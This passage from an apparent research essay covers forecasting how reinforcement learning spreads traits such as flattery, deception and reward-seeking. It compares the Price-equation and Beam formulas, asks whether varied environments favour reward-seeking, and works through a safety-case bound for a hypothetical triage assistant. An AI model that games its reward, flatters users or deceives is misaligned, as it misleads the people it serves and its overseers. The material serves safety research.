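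Related work from November 2026 uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to describe this kind of change. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) gives an approximate version for one update:

change in a trait's average ≈ η × Cov(trait, reward)

Here η is the step size and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers with the trait tend to earn more reward. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, and these earn an average reward of 0.6, while the others average 0.4. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05. With a step size of 0.1, one update raises the share of flattering answers from 50% to about 50.5%, even if flattery isn't a grading criterion.

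*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) showed this effect in a small table of actions. The reward depended only on an action's quality, but a separate trait became more common when it correlated positively with quality and less common when it correlated negatively. If no action had the trait, its frequency could not change. The paper then tested the equation on small language models.

In its full form, the Price equation is an identity, so it fits any change after the fact. It becomes a forecast only with an added premise about how reward will change each answer's probability, and that premise can be wrong. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a different one. In its formula, the pressure on a behavior also depends on how often the model already shows it:

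rate of change of the log-odds ≈ 2κηg × π(1 − π)

π is the share of answers with the behavior, g is its advantage in reward, and κη is a constant for the training method. At π = 50%, the last factor is 0.25, but at 1% it is about 0.01, so a rare behavior spreads very slowly at first.

The two formulas give very different forecasts for rare traits. If the reward advantage stays constant, the covariance formula, extended over a whole run, predicts that a trait that starts at 0.1% of answers takes 1.5 times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 1%. The Beam formula predicts that it takes more than nine times as long. Researchers could train a model to show a harmless trait at each of these rates, reward it, and see which forecast is closer. The result would matter to a developer who finds deception in one answer per thousand and wants to know how soon it could become common.

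The *Beam Model Technical Report* compared predicted and actual gains in reward across 318 training runs. The model's behavior before reinforcement learning helped predict the results of training, but some behaviors became much more or less common during training. Forecasts were more accurate when they combined a behavior's initial frequency with its advantage under the reward.

Forecasts of this kind also have premises that developers can test. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* estimates how much a reward model rewards a feature by deleting the feature from answers, leaving every other character unchanged, and recording the average drop in score. The forecast can go wrong if the feature usually comes with something else that earns reward, as formatting often comes with length, or if repetition lowers the feature's value, so that a thirteenth bullet point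 adds less than the first.

The framework from van der Weij and colleagues predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training will favor strategies that work in many environments, including seeking reward for its own sake. If 10,000 episodes are split evenly among ten environments, a habit that helps in only one of them can be reinforced in 1,000 episodes. With a thousand environments, it can be reinforced in only ten. A strategy that helps everywhere can be reinforced in all 10,000 episodes in both cases.

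*Physics of RL* had found a similar pattern in a toy model. The rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more variety it took for it to dominate, and the boundary was roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

A good test would train copies of one model with the same total computing power but different numbers of environments, then measure each copy with the method from Højmark and colleagues. The researchers should publish the predicted increase first and repeat each run several times. Comparing unrelated models is much less informative. In December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the measurement on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. It did not find the increase seen in OpenAI's o3. This is a reason not to assume that all such training produces reward-seeking, but it neither confirms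 nor refutes the prediction about the variety of environments, because the two models differ in many other ways.

The covariance formula predicts no change in a trait that never appears in the training answers, but a neural network's shared weights could still produce new behavior after deployment. Even if the formula's forecasts were well tested, a safety case would need separate evidence about traits that nobody has observed yet.

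### One theorem, with a test for each premise

A hypothetical health service shows how a theorem could enter a safety case. Its chat assistant deals with minor complaints, and for each patient it either gives advice or hands the conversation to a nurse. The old version chose at random, giving advice 20% of the time. The developer has now trained a neural network to choose, and wants to claim that at most 2% of patients will need urgent care within a week.

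The developer can estimate this rate from the old version's logs with the same importance weights that website operators use. The largest possible weight is 1/0.2 = 5. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality then gives, with 99% confidence,

true rate ≤ estimated rate + 5 × √(ln 100 / 2n)

where n is the number of patients in the logs. If n is 100,000 and the estimate is 1%, the limit is 3.4%, which is too high to support the claim. With a million patients, it is 1.76%, which is low enough. The network can be of any size, and its training may have broken every condition for convergence, because the inequality concerns only its choices and their outcomes. But it does have premises of its own:

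| Premise | Test | If the test fails |
|---|---|---|
| The logged probabilities are correct | Recompute a sample of them, and check that the weights average about 1 | Correct the log or drop the claim |
| The old version could make every choice that the new one makes | Check that no logged probability is below 20% | Exclude those patients from the new system |
| The developer chose the network without using these logs | Lock the logs away until the network is final | Use a wider margin or collect new data |
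| The records include every case of urgent care | Call a random sample of patients | Raise the limit to allow for missing cases |
| The patients are independent, and future ones will be similar | Use one conversation per patient, and compare recent months with earlier ones | Suspend the claim and collect new data |

Either of two small failures would be enough to defeat the claim. If the developer had used the logs to choose the best of 100 networks, allowing for all 100 would raise the limit to 2.07%. If the records missed a third of urgent cases whichever choice the assistant made, the limit would be 2.64%.

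Steier recommends a similar check of how well the data cover a new policy, and advises against deployment when coverage is poor. Steier also describes policy certificates, which give an upper limit on how far a policy falls short of the best possible policy in each episode, so an operator can monitor the policy during use. These certificates also depend on assumptions, which are harder to test for a neural network than the ones in the table.

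The last premise in the table needs attention for as long as the assistant is in use. Logs can't show that next year's patients will be similar, so the safety case should name the changes that would invalidate it, such as a new disease or an expansion to another country. The method also depends on some patients in the logs having already been harmed. It can support a claim about urgent visits that affect one patient in a hundred, but not about a disaster that the operator can't allow to happen even once.
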